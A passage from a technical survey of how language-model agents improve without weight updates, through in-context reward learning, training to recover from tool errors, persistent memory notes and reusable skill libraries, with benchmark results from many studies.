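Here *a* is an action, *r* is its reward, and π_θ is the fixed rule that turns the record into the next action. A fixed rule, such as "choose the action with the highest average reward so far", can still produce better actions as its input grows. In-context reinforcement learning means improving through trial and reward in this way, without changing the weights.

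Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, deliberately trained a network to do this. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many small tasks, such as finding an invisible goal in a dark room, and saved the complete history of each run, from clumsy early episodes to skilled late ones. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action from the history before it. To predict well across several episodes, the network had to capture how the algorithm's behavior improves with experience, not just how an expert acts. On new tasks of the same kind, it improved from one episode to the next with its weights fixed. The method needed a context longer than one episode, since a single episode contains little evidence of improvement.

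*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) found that general language models improve in a similar setting without this special training. The model received a numerical score after each answer, and the next prompt contained all earlier answers with their scores. Answers improved as this record grew, even when the model scored its own answers. The paper concluded that reinforcement learning emerges while a language model is in use.

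A later experiment casts doubt on that explanation. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks and found that flipping, randomizing or removing the rewards hardly changed the improvement curve, even when the models were told to explore or to reason about the rewards. Shuffled or corrupted records of past attempts also worked as well as real ones. If a model improves just as much when bad answers carry high scores, it is not learning which answers were good. Kwon and colleagues argue that this is closer to ordinary in-context learning, where examples can help without giving correct information about the task. Their result applies to raw lists of attempts and scores, not to written diagnoses, and gives some reason to prefer the diagnoses.

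An agent that learns by trial also has to explore. Researchers often study this with a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards are unknown. If option A gives a reward on the first try and option B doesn't, an agent that always picks the option with the better record may never discover that B's average reward is higher. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that language models given only a general goal settled on an option early in this way. Direct instructions to explore helped, but the models still had difficulty when the rewards were close together.

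*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that giving options meaningful labels makes models explore less. This improves results when the better-sounding option is better, and makes them much worse when it isn't. A conventional bandit algorithm ignores the labels.

Training on bandit problems doesn't necessarily solve this. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), trained models had lower regret, which is the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best option. But they settled on a choice sooner than the untrained model and more often abandoned the best option for good. They did better on average partly by committing to an option based on early results. The same weakness may explain Reflexion's trouble on WebShop, where Shinn and colleagues concluded that the agent needed to try more varied searches.

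### Training agents to recover from failed tool calls

Agents in real use run into expired passwords, overloaded servers and missing records, and a general instruction to reflect doesn't prepare them well for these problems. Researchers have therefore started to train agents directly to recover from such errors. PALADIN, which Arunkumar and colleagues describe in their survey, learns to diagnose an error and correct the next call from a large collection of failed tool calls.

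*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) uses a simple signal to train a model to reflect on its failures. The model writes a reflection only after a verifier rejects its first answer, then tries again. If the second answer succeeds, training rewards the reflection, so no human has to judge what a good reflection looks like.

In *Re-ReST*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model, the reflector, to correct an agent's failed attempts, and then trained the agent on the corrected versions. With three attempts per question and no reflector, a Llama-2 agent solved 37.1 percent of its HotPotQA training questions. Adding an untrained reflector raised this to 43.7 percent, and a trained one raised it to 50.8 percent. Even with up to six attempts per question, the agent alone solved fewer questions than it did with the trained reflector, so the gain didn't come only from extra tries, although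 training the reflector took additional computation.

Agent-Reflex, released in October 2026, applies this idea to tool failures on a larger scale. It has three stages.

The first stage collects errors and lessons. Dong and colleagues ran agents on nine public benchmarks, recorded 177,700 tool responses, of which 24,510 were errors, and sorted the errors into eight types. The most common were unavailable servers, refused permissions and timeouts. They then built 557 simulated services modeled on real ones, each with a database, working tools and 60 tasks that a program could check. As nine models attempted the tasks, the researchers replaced tool responses with errors at a rate of 20 percent. A separate run of one of these models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote 1,170 recovery rules. Under one rule for a hotel service, an agent should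 treat a payment link as the start of a booking, not as proof of payment.

The second stage turns the rules into training examples of three kinds:

- The researchers restore a failed attempt to the point just before its first mistake, and Qwen3-8B continues with the relevant rule as a hint.
- The model restarts the whole task with the hint, in case the original plan was at fault.
- A simulated user interrupts with a correction. Some corrections are deliberately wrong, so that the model doesn't learn to obey every one.

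A verifier keeps only the continuations that complete the task. The researchers then delete the hint from the first two kinds of example, so the model has to learn to recover without it. With ordinary successes added, the training set has 54,000 records.

The third stage is reinforcement learning on 2,500 further tasks. The model makes eight attempts at each task, two of them with simulated errors, and a verifier scores the results. A single score at the end of a long attempt doesn't show which step deserves credit, so training also uses a second signal. The same model, now with the recovery rule in its prompt, rereads the attempt and calculates how likely it would have been to produce each token. Training strengthens the tokens the rule makes more likely. The finished model needs neither the rules nor a separate reflection step.

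The next table compares it with GPT-5.2 and other methods that start from Qwen3-8B. EnvScaler trains agents in many simulated environments, and NoisyAgent trains them with disturbed instructions and tool responses. The first score column averages results from five tool-use benchmarks. The second shows results from AgentNoiseBench, which adds faulty tool responses and confusing user messages.

| Agent | Tool use | With disturbances |
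|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2 | 12.3 |
| Reflexion | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| NoisyAgent | 43.4 | 25.9 |
| EnvScaler | 50.9 | 18.2 |
| Agent-Reflex | 58.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 55.8 |

Disturbances threw Agent-Reflex off course in 28.5 percent of attempts, compared with 56.1 percent for the original model. Agent-Reflex was not trained on AgentNoiseBench, so it had learned more than how to handle one particular set of simulated errors. Removing any of the three kinds of training example lowered the scores, and removing the first kind lowered them the most.

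Qwen3-8B produced all the attempts it trained on, but a much larger model diagnosed the errors and wrote the rules, so the gain doesn't come purely from a small model learning from its own mistakes. The tests also measure recovery during a task, and don't compare it with spending the same computation on fresh attempts. Faulty tool responses still cut Agent-Reflex's score from 62.1 to 38.4 percent on the customer-service part of AgentNoiseBench. Dong and colleagues add that their rules come from a fixed snapshot of the services, so they may have to collect the lessons again if a tool starts working differently.

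## Keeping notes from one task to the next

Memory notes carry lessons from one task to the next without changing the model's weights. By contrast, Reflexion uses each reflection only on the task that produced it, and Agent-Reflex keeps its lessons by retraining the model. For a note to help, the agent has to write down something useful, store it intact, find it at the right moment, and correct it if it is wrong.

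Four designs handle these steps differently. In *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an agent practises on training tasks and then draws general rules from the record. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a page of notes to revise after every problem. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), or ACE, keeps a longer "playbook" of separate entries. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores short lessons and searches them.

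| Design | What the agent writes | What it loads for a new task | How the notes change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | General rules, plus records of successful attempts | All the rules and the most similar successes | The model adds, edits or votes on single rules |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Strategies and code that seem reusable | The whole page, in the basic version | The model rewrites the whole page |
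| ACE | Separate entries with counters | The whole playbook | A program merges in small changes |
| ReasoningBank | Up to three lessons per attempt | Lessons from the most similar past task | The agent only adds lessons |

### Deciding what to write

An agent usually has to decide what to note before it knows what its next task will be. ExpeL waits until it has collected a set of attempts. A model then compares a failure with a success at the same task to find what made the difference, and looks for patterns that several successes share. It writes what it finds as rules, each with a starting importance score of 2. The score rises if the model later agrees with the rule and falls if it disagrees, and a rule is deleted when its score reaches zero. ExpeL raised success on AlfWorld's household tasks from 40 to 59 percent and accuracy on HotPotQA from 28 to 39 percent.

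In ReasoningBank, a language model judges after each task whether the agent succeeded, without using an answer key, and the agent then writes down lessons from the attempt. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5 to 48.8 percent. On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised the success rate from 46.5 to 49.7 percent.

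How well an agent chooses also depends on its model. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (6 November 2026) compared several generations of Claude. One experiment used a task from Continual Learning Bench, which tests whether agents improve with experience. The models answered a series of questions by querying a database. Each question began a new session, and only a directory of notes carried over. After each answer, the model received the correct one and could write a note. 박정환 (2026) gives the mean rewards in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, a Korean summary of the study.

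| Model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 |

The two newer models started higher, but all three finished at nearly the same level, so notes improved the newer ones less. The task also suits note-taking unusually well, because the models get the correct answer after every attempt, which happens in few jobs.

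The notes changed from model to model, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the study. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about why an answer had been wrong. Opus 4.7 merged its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to record a failure, propose a cause, test it, and then save a rule along with how it had verified the rule.

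Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times in ten. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and test its guesses almost doubled its score, so it had probably gained little from its notes before then.

Stronger models needed less direction. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 benefited from a memory folder once they were told it existed. 机器之心 reports that both lost most of the gain when Anthropic told them to save only failures. One likely reason is that confirmed answers show which tables and definitions worked, and the rule kept the models from saving those answers. ReasoningBank's result doesn't conflict with this, because its agent learned from failures as well as successes.

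An agent can also write down too much. Anthropic had Claude models play *Pokémon Red*, a long role-playing game, and compared their notes after about 10,000 steps. According to 机器之心, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders, with a file for every battle, item and character it met, and had won one badge, the game's marker of progress. Fable 5 had four badges and nine files in two folders, plus a top-level file called global.md. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, gives the total as ten, presumably counting global.md.

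Sonnet 3.7's detailed records kept going out of date as the game moved on, and the model spent more and more time on them. Around step 10,000 it began a fourth "main" memory folder, and over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and made no move in the game. Fable 5 left out anything the screen would show again, such as its money or position, and kept plans and rules it would otherwise have had to work out again.

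Even some of those rules look doubtful. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, Fable 5 changed the rhythm of its button presses and succeeded at once. It then saved a rule to change the rhythm after three failures. Catching depends partly on chance, so one success is weak evidence for the rule.

Opus 5.5 also kept a small set of notes, and it finished the game. The better players kept fewer notes, but these models differ in much more than their note-taking, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their progress the notes caused.

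### Storing notes without losing detail

Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps everything on one page. After each problem, a model reads the old page *M*ₜ, the problem *x*ₜ and its own answer *y*ₜ, and writes a complete new page:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *R*(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *y*ₜ)

Here *R* is the rewriting step, which needs no answer key. In the Game of 24, where a player has to make 24 from four given numbers, GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 10 to 99 percent after the model saved a Python program that finds the solution and began reusing it.

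The weakness is that each rewrite can drop details. If each rewrite keeps a given detail with probability 0.98, the detail has only about a 36 percent chance of lasting through 50 rewrites. Models also tend to summarize when they rewrite, so a specific warning can become a general one and then disappear.

An agent can lose most of its notes in a single rewrite, which the ACE paper calls context collapse. The paper describes a run on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, in which the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent scored with no notes.

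ACE avoids it by never asking a model to write the whole memory again. One model attempts the task, a second reads the attempt and draws lessons, and a third turns the lessons into a small set of changes, Δₜ. Ordinary code then applies them:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = merge(*M*ₜ, Δₜ)

Each entry has an identifier and two counters, which record how often it has helped and how often it has done harm. Adding an entry about refunds can't shorten the entry about cents, because the code adds new entries without rewriting the others. A separate step finds playbook entries with nearly the same meaning and removes the duplicates.

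On AppWorld, ACE raised the average score of an agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4 to 59.4 percent. The agent still reached 57.2 percent without correct answers to learn from, because it could see whether its code ran. ACE beat competing methods by an average of 10.6 points on agent tasks and 8.6 points on finance tasks. But its careful edits can preserve wrong lessons as well as right ones. On a test of labelling figures in financial reports, where the agent had no answer key and little other feedback, accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3 percent.

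Shared notes can also lose detail when agents overwrite each other's entries. In a simulated company takeover, Anthropic had several agents record the terms of many contracts in one table. 机器之心 reports that the agents overwrote each other's entries and that a legal brief based on the table covered only 41 of the 57 facts the graders wanted. Coverage improved after Claude reviewed the failures and rewrote the note-keeping instructions so that each contract had its own page, written by one agent, with the terms quoted word for word.

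Keeping all the detail doesn't guarantee that a later reader can use it. In one test from *StaleBench* (2026), a benchmark of outdated memories, a larger model merged separate statements into short biographies, such as a full list of someone's employers with dates. These entries were 332 characters long, compared with 59 for a smaller model's entries. A model answered 61.3 percent of questions correctly using the biographies and 83.3 percent using the shorter entries. Part of the drop came from biographies that continued past the period the test covered, so the model gave answers that were true today but that the test marked wrong.

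### Finding the right note

An agent can load all its notes when it has only a few, but once it has many, it has to select among them, and loading more than it needs can hurt its performance. On WebArena's shopping tasks, ReasoningBank's agent succeeded 39.0 percent of the time with no lessons and 49.7 percent with lessons from the single most similar past task. With lessons from four past tasks, its success rate fell to 44.4 percent.

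A search can also miss the relevant note. Lorica describes an agent framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six entries before each task. The right rule was among them 40 of the 154 times a puzzle recurred.

Anthropic deals with this by arranging memory in layers, which 박정환 sets out as follows:

- Transcripts are the complete record of what the user asked and what the agent did and saw.
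- Memory notes hold the observations, rules and plans that the agent chose to keep.
- Representations, such as a wiki, gather what the notes and records contain on a topic and link related pages.
- Injected context is a short text that the harness loads at the start of every session.

The agent doesn't have to search for the top layer, or even know there is anything to look for. But everything in that layer takes up space in every session, any mistake in it affects every session, and models follow long instructions less reliably than short ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, as 机器之心 explains. This opening section is an index to the rest.

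Anthropic tested the wiki layer on about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Over 128 sessions, agents running Opus 5 wrote linked pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the files. Researchers then asked 25 questions about the files and measured the share of grading criteria that each answer met. 机器之心 reports scores of 53 percent with search alone, 48 percent with the wiki alone and 61 percent with both. The wiki alone had scored 13 percent after only two sessions. Using both also saved about 20,000 tokens per question, though building and maintaining a wiki takes computation too.

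The wiki helped most when an answer drew on several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, agents with a wiki scored 87 percent and agents with search alone scored 73 percent. In another legal task, where a single file usually contained the answer, the wiki gave no clear advantage. In a third, Claude turned ten documents into 68 wiki pages that took up 1.77 times as much space as the originals. Because these experiments used existing company files rather than records of Claude's own attempts, they test how well an agent can organize information more than how well it learns from experience.

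An agent that has the right note still has to use it well. *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), a post from the AI memory company Engram, describes using reinforcement learning to train models to use a fixed set of good notes. Their accuracy rose by 7 to 20 points, which suggests that untrained models miss much of the benefit of their notes.

### Correcting notes between tasks

Consolidation grew out of the idea that a model can do useful work while nobody is asking it anything. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, started from the usual arrangement, in which a model receives some background *c* and a question *q* together and uses a computing budget *B* to produce an answer *a*:

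*T*_B(*q*, *c*) → *a*

Often the background is available long before the question. The model can then rewrite it in advance, adding conclusions that a later question may need, and answer from the new version *c*′ with a much smaller budget *b*:

*S*(*c*) → *c*′, then *T*_b(*q*, *c*′) → *a*

The sales agent could work out monthly totals overnight, for example, before a manager asked for one.

To test this, the researchers split maths problems into background and question. With the rewritten background, models needed about a fifth of the computation at question time to reach the same accuracy. Using more computation in advance raised accuracy by up to 13 percent on one set of problems and 18 percent on another. When ten questions shared the same background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming computation costs ten times as much while a user is waiting.

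The method worked best when the background made the question easy to predict. On the easier problems, a model allowed plenty of computation at question time did slightly better without the preparation. Lin and colleagues suggest that the extra conclusions may have distracted it.

Sleep-time compute draws conclusions from the background and assumes the background is correct, but an agent's notes may be wrong. Anthropic's "dreaming", announced on 6 May 2026, therefore also looks for errors. According to InventiveHQ, the agent reads its notes alongside a batch of recent transcripts, merges duplicates and settles contradictions in favor of the newest information. The newest information can also be wrong, but the system keeps every earlier version of a note, which Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says allows recovery to an earlier point.

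An example of a correction comes from *Pokémon Red*. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A one-way drop near the entrance sends the player back along the earlier route. Claude used a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, as a landmark, but wrote in its notes that the building was on the eastern side. So when Claude left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and recorded Mt. Moon as finished. A few steps later it fell down the drop. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided that it had walked too far west.

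Anthropic then continued the game from this point with and without consolidation. 机器之心 reports that without it, the wrong note stayed in place and Claude returned to the earlier route three times, retreated to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City. In the other run, the consolidation step compared the notes with the transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the note. Claude then walked straight back to Mt. Moon and reached the city.

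This is a single case, so it can't show how often consolidation finds an error or introduces a new one. Consolidation worked here because the transcripts still contained evidence of where the building was. Checking old transcripts can't reveal that a note has become false since the agent wrote it.

### When an old note is worse than none

If the sales company switched its amounts from cents to dollars, an agent that still followed its old note would report revenue 100 times too low, while an agent without notes would now get it right.

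Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, call this memory pollution. In their main experiment, a hidden rule determined which way of using a tool would succeed. After a stable period in which the agent built up its memory, the rule changed. Over 50 runs, success rates during the full reversal were:

| Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Keeps every note | 0.210 |
| Replaces a note after a new success | 0.210 |
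| None | 0.309 |
| TEPA | 0.950 |

An agent that kept every note did about a third worse than one with no memory. Replacing old notes didn't help, because the system replaced a note only after a different approach had succeeded, and the old note made the agent less likely to try one. A version of the experiment with real files gave almost the same results.

The paper also works out when notes become harmful. Let ξ be the chance that an outdated note reaches the agent, η the chance that the agent follows it, and *b* the benefit from whatever notes are still correct. Notes do more harm than good when

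ξη > *b*

If an outdated note turns up half the time and the agent follows it in 60 percent of those cases, the agent's success rate falls by 30 percentage points. The other notes have to raise the success rate by more than that to justify having a memory.

TEPA gives each note a key, which identifies what the note is about, and a value, which is its current claim. It counts later evidence that supports the note, *s*, and evidence that conflicts with it, *f*, and estimates the note's reliability as

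(*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2)

TEPA withdraws a note when this falls below 0.3, provided there are at least five observations. That test alone would be slow, because a note with 20 confirmations would need 49 contradictions before it failed. TEPA therefore also withdraws a note if its recent success rate falls below 0.34, once at least three outcomes are available. The agent no longer retrieves withdrawn notes, but people can inspect them in an archive.

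The gap between 0.210 and 0.309 probably overstates the danger for current agents. In the tool experiments, fixed programs made the decisions to keep a language model's randomness from affecting the results. A capable model might notice that a note no longer fits what it sees. The researchers also defined the keys in advance, whereas a real system might fail to recognise that two differently worded notes are about the same thing.

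Other experiments found smaller losses. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) examined conclusions that stay in memory after the fact they came from has been corrected. For instance, someone might correct the sales agent's note about cents but leave another note, calculated from it, that the average order is 80 cents. Across 462 questions, accuracy was 90.7 percent when the false conclusion stayed in memory and 99.6 percent when it was removed. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1 percent, so the loss came from the conclusion's content rather than the extra text.

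*STALE* (2026), a benchmark with 400 cases in which new information conflicts with old, found that models could identify a memory as out of date and still fail to apply the new information. Questions that assumed the old fact was still true were especially likely to mislead them.

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) recommends overwriting old values of facts that often change, such as addresses and schedules, instead of keeping them alongside new ones. When agents retrieved both an old and a new value with nothing to show which was current, they averaged the two, asked the user or chose the old one. A summary that a model rewrote after every episode handled updates well. The kind of rewriting that loses detail in Dynamic Cheatsheet can therefore also remove outdated facts, while a store of separate entries needs another way to remove them.

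Deleting outdated entries can also remove unrelated ones. *StaleBench* tested a method in which a model decides, for each new statement, whether to keep, rewrite or delete each of the five most similar entries. Only 1.3 percent of the answers were out of date. But for 13.3 percent of the facts, a search returned no version, because the model had deleted entries about people or things that the new statement didn't concern. TEPA's archive guards against permanent loss, but it stores records that may never be needed again. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites a survey of 435 papers that found more work on accumulating and retrieving memories than on governing or deleting them.

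## Building a library of reusable skills

A skill is a saved procedure that an agent can run again, while a memory note only gives it information that it still has to work out how to act on. With a skill, the sales agent could run a saved script that checks the units, instead of writing its revenue query again every month with only a note about cents. One skill can also call another, so an agent can build long procedures out of short ones.

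### Voyager

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) described an early agent of this kind, which used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. The game has no fixed ending. Players gather materials and craft tools, and each level of tool (wood, stone, iron, diamond) makes the next one possible. The agent worked in a loop, and its only overall goal was to discover as many different things as it could.

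1. GPT-4 proposes a task, given the agent's inventory, its surroundings and the tasks it has completed or failed. The prompt asks for something new but not too hard. The researchers call this an automatic curriculum.
2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task. The prompt includes the most relevant stored skills, which the new program can call.
3. The program runs in the game, and any errors go into the next prompt. In one case GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which Minecraft doesn't have, and switched to a wooden axe after seeing the error.
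4. A second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the task succeeded and suggests a correction if it didn't. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
5. If the check passes, the harness stores the program under a short description. An embedding model turns the description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For a later task, GPT-3.5 sketches a solution and the harness retrieves the five skills that match the sketch best.

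Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the competing agents. It was the only agent to make a diamond tool, though it did so in just one of three runs. Its lead is partly due to the fact that the researchers had to adapt the other agents from text tasks unrelated to Minecraft.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the skills carried over by emptying the agent's inventory, starting a new world and setting four unfamiliar tasks. With its library, Voyager succeeded in all 12 runs and needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds per task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 runs and needed an average of 26 to 36 rounds, so the library mostly made Voyager faster at tasks it could already do. AutoGPT, another agent in the comparison, failed every run on its own but succeeded in 4 of 12 with Voyager's library.

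Other parts of the design had a larger effect on how much the agent discovered. Replacing the curriculum with a random one cut the number of items discovered by 93 percent, because some tasks are impossible until the agent has the right tools. Removing the success check cut the number by 73 percent. Without the library, the agent began well but levelled off later. The success check sometimes made mistakes, such as failing to count a piece of spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

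### The Agent Skills format

Voyager's skills were functions written for one game. In October 2025, Anthropic introduced a general format called Agent Skills, which all the major agent harnesses now support. A skill in this format is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file begins with a name and a short description of what the skill does and when to use it, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SimSkill* that written instructions let a model adapt a procedure to a new situation, while a script carries out exactly the same steps every time.

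The sales agent's skill might have the description "Checks the units of money columns. Use before adding up or comparing amounts." Its instructions would explain how to compare a few rows with the ledger, and a script would do the comparison.

At first the harness shows the model only each skill's name and description. The model opens the full instructions if the description fits its task, and the scripts and reference documents only when it needs them. This keeps irrelevant skills from filling up the context window. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills on code-hosting sites and marketplaces, including some duplicates, and found that a typical instruction file is about 1,200 tokens long. Loading 150 of these at once would take 180,000 tokens. However, the model may never open a skill with a vague description, even if its instructions are good.

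### What human-written and self-written skills add

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance and cybersecurity. Human contributors supplied the skills, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a task. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, running each one on every task three times with the skills and three times without them. On average, the skills raised the success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points across combinations.

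Skills helped most in natural science, where they added 28.8 points. They added only 11.6 points in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, probably because models learn more of the standard procedures in those two fields during training. The skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases because they prescribed an elaborate procedure when a simpler one would have worked.

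The researchers also had three of the agents write their own skills before solving each task. The table shows each agent's success rate without skills and the percentage-point change with each kind of skill.

| Agent | No skills | Human-written | Self-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 | −11.5 |

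Some of the self-written skills contained mistakes stated confidently, and others went unused because the agent never found them while solving the task. Writing the skills also took effort away from the task itself. But the agents wrote them before trying anything, so they had no experience to draw on. The result shows that a model gains little from writing down what it already knows, but not whether it can write a useful skill after a failure.

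A later experiment suggests that it can. In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built SkillPlumber, in which an agent revises a skill after each failed run. Before the revision, a second model labels every instruction in the skill as followed, not followed or not relevant to that run. The labels help distinguish failures caused by a wrong instruction from those in which the agent ignored a good one. In the paper's example, a skill tells the agent to report a total in US dollars. The agent sees that every order is in euros, decides that no conversion is needed, and fails. The instruction was right, so the revision keeps it and adds that it applies even when all the orders share one currency.

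The researchers used 207 tasks, including the 87 from SkillsBench. The table shows how many each agent solved.

| Agent | No skill | Skill written in advance | After up to five revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 88 | 90 | 143 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 85 | 90 | 146 |
| OpenHands with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 71 | 134 |

Skills written in advance made almost no difference here, whereas they lowered scores on SkillsBench. Revision did make a large difference. On the SkillsBench tasks alone, GPT-5.5 reached 68 percent, about the same as it scored with human-written skills in Li and colleagues' experiment.

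That comparison overstates the benefit of the revised skills, because the agent learned after each run whether it had passed and stopped at its first success. Extra attempts explain part of the gain. When GPT-5.5 got five more runs with its original skills, it solved 48 of the 87 tasks at least once, compared with 59 after revision. The rest of the gain seems to come from the skills themselves. Tan and colleagues took the 52 tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed at first and ran them three more times with fresh agents. Agents with the revised skills solved an average of 22 tasks per run, while those with the original skills solved 7.

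However, the agent revised and tested each skill on the same task, so the results are evidence of memorization, not generalization.

### Learning skills through practice

SimSkill tests generalization better, because its agent practises on one set of tasks and the researchers test it on another. Like Voyager, it sets its own tasks, here in a traffic simulator called SUMO. One agent searches the library and the record of past failures for a gap and proposes a task to fill it. A second agent writes and runs the simulation. A third, the critic, checks the results and can reject them. Each task gets at most three attempts. The model then saves anything it judges new and reusable, storing procedures as skills and facts about the simulator in a set of linked pages.

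In one task, the agent built a traffic-light controller that predicts when cars will arrive. The critic rejected the first version because the agent had tested it with only one minimum green-light time, 8 seconds, which had determined most of the controller's decisions. The critic accepted the second version. Although this version didn't show that prediction improves traffic, the agent saved the method for building and testing such controllers. The agent also updated an older skill with a rule to try several settings before comparing controllers.

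Failed tasks can be useful too. The agent concluded three times that SUMO couldn't simulate a bike-sharing scheme properly, and each time the critic showed that its reasoning was wrong. The agent saved no skill from this, but it wrote a page on what SUMO can and can't do.

After about 80 hours of practice with Claude Opus 5, the library had grown from 5 skills to 150 and from 10 pages to 153. Liu and colleagues then froze the library and tested it with three other models on two sets of 40 new tasks. Compared with plain Claude Code, the full system raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 34 to 38 on the first set and from 19 to 27 on the harder second set. Qwen3.7-Max improved from 13 to 23 and from 0 to 2. GLM-5.2 solved one task fewer on the first set and the same number on the second.

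The library accounted for only part of the gain. On the first set, SimSkill's harness raised Qwen's score from 13 to 16 with an empty memory. Adding only the skills raised it to 20, only the pages to 19, and both to 23. The full system also raised DeepSeek's median cost per task on that set from $0.49 to $0.78. Because Opus 5 built the library and other models used it, the gains may partly reflect Opus 5's existing knowledge. The experiment doesn't show how much Opus 5 would gain from its own practice.

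### Merging skills and insights

SimSkill's critic can run a simulation to check a claim, but many tasks have no such test. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoLib, a system for such tasks. Its library holds skills and "insights", short lessons about common mistakes. The model makes several attempts at a problem, each with a different sample of library entries in its prompt. It then scores the attempts itself, for example by running tests it has written or by checking which answer is most common.

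The model extracts new skills and insights from the best attempt. For each one, the harness finds the most similar entry in the library, and the model merges the two if they serve the same purpose. Merging saves space and makes entries more general. For example, the sales agent's script for converting cents in the orders table and its script for converting pence in the refunds table could become one script for any money column.

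EvoLib also estimates how useful each entry is. For an entry *z* on a given problem, it calculates

log(average score of attempts with *z*) − log(average score of attempts without *z*)

If attempts at a problem scored 0.6 on average with an entry and 0.4 without it, EvoLib gives the entry a value of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It averages this value over all the problems where it has tried the entry, and samples entries with higher averages more often. Skills also get credit if the attempts that produced them scored above average. The scores come from the model's own judgment and may be wrong, but averaging reduces the effect of occasional mistakes.

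The next table shows the percentage of problems solved by the model alone and by three methods with the same computing budget: EvoLib, choosing the best of many separate answers, and Dynamic Cheatsheet. The model was GPT-4o on BigCodeBench and o4-mini on the other tests.

| Test | Model alone | Best of many | Dynamic Cheatsheet | EvoLib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT (competition maths) | 57.0 | 74.2 | 66.7 | 77.4 |
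| BigCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 37.2 | 35.8 | 40.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 58.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| PDDL (planning) | 62.8 | – | 65.0 | 72.8 |

On the first three tests, EvoLib went through the problems repeatedly, and most of its gain over the model alone came from the extra attempts. Choosing the best of many answers, without a library, came within about 4 points of EvoLib. Another method without a shared library matched it on LiveCodeBench. PDDL is a better test of learning across tasks because the agent met each task only once. EvoLib scored 10 points higher there than the model alone. Xu and colleagues expect EvoLib to work best where checking an answer is easier than producing one, the same condition that favors intrinsic self-correction.

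### Testing a skill before storing it

A procedure that worked once may not be worth keeping, because it may include steps that did nothing or work only on the data from that run. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes a system that tests each new skill before adding it to the library. If the skill includes code, the agent can also generate tests for it and revise the skill if it fails. These tests are only as good as the model that writes them, as Reflexion's trouble with MBPP showed.

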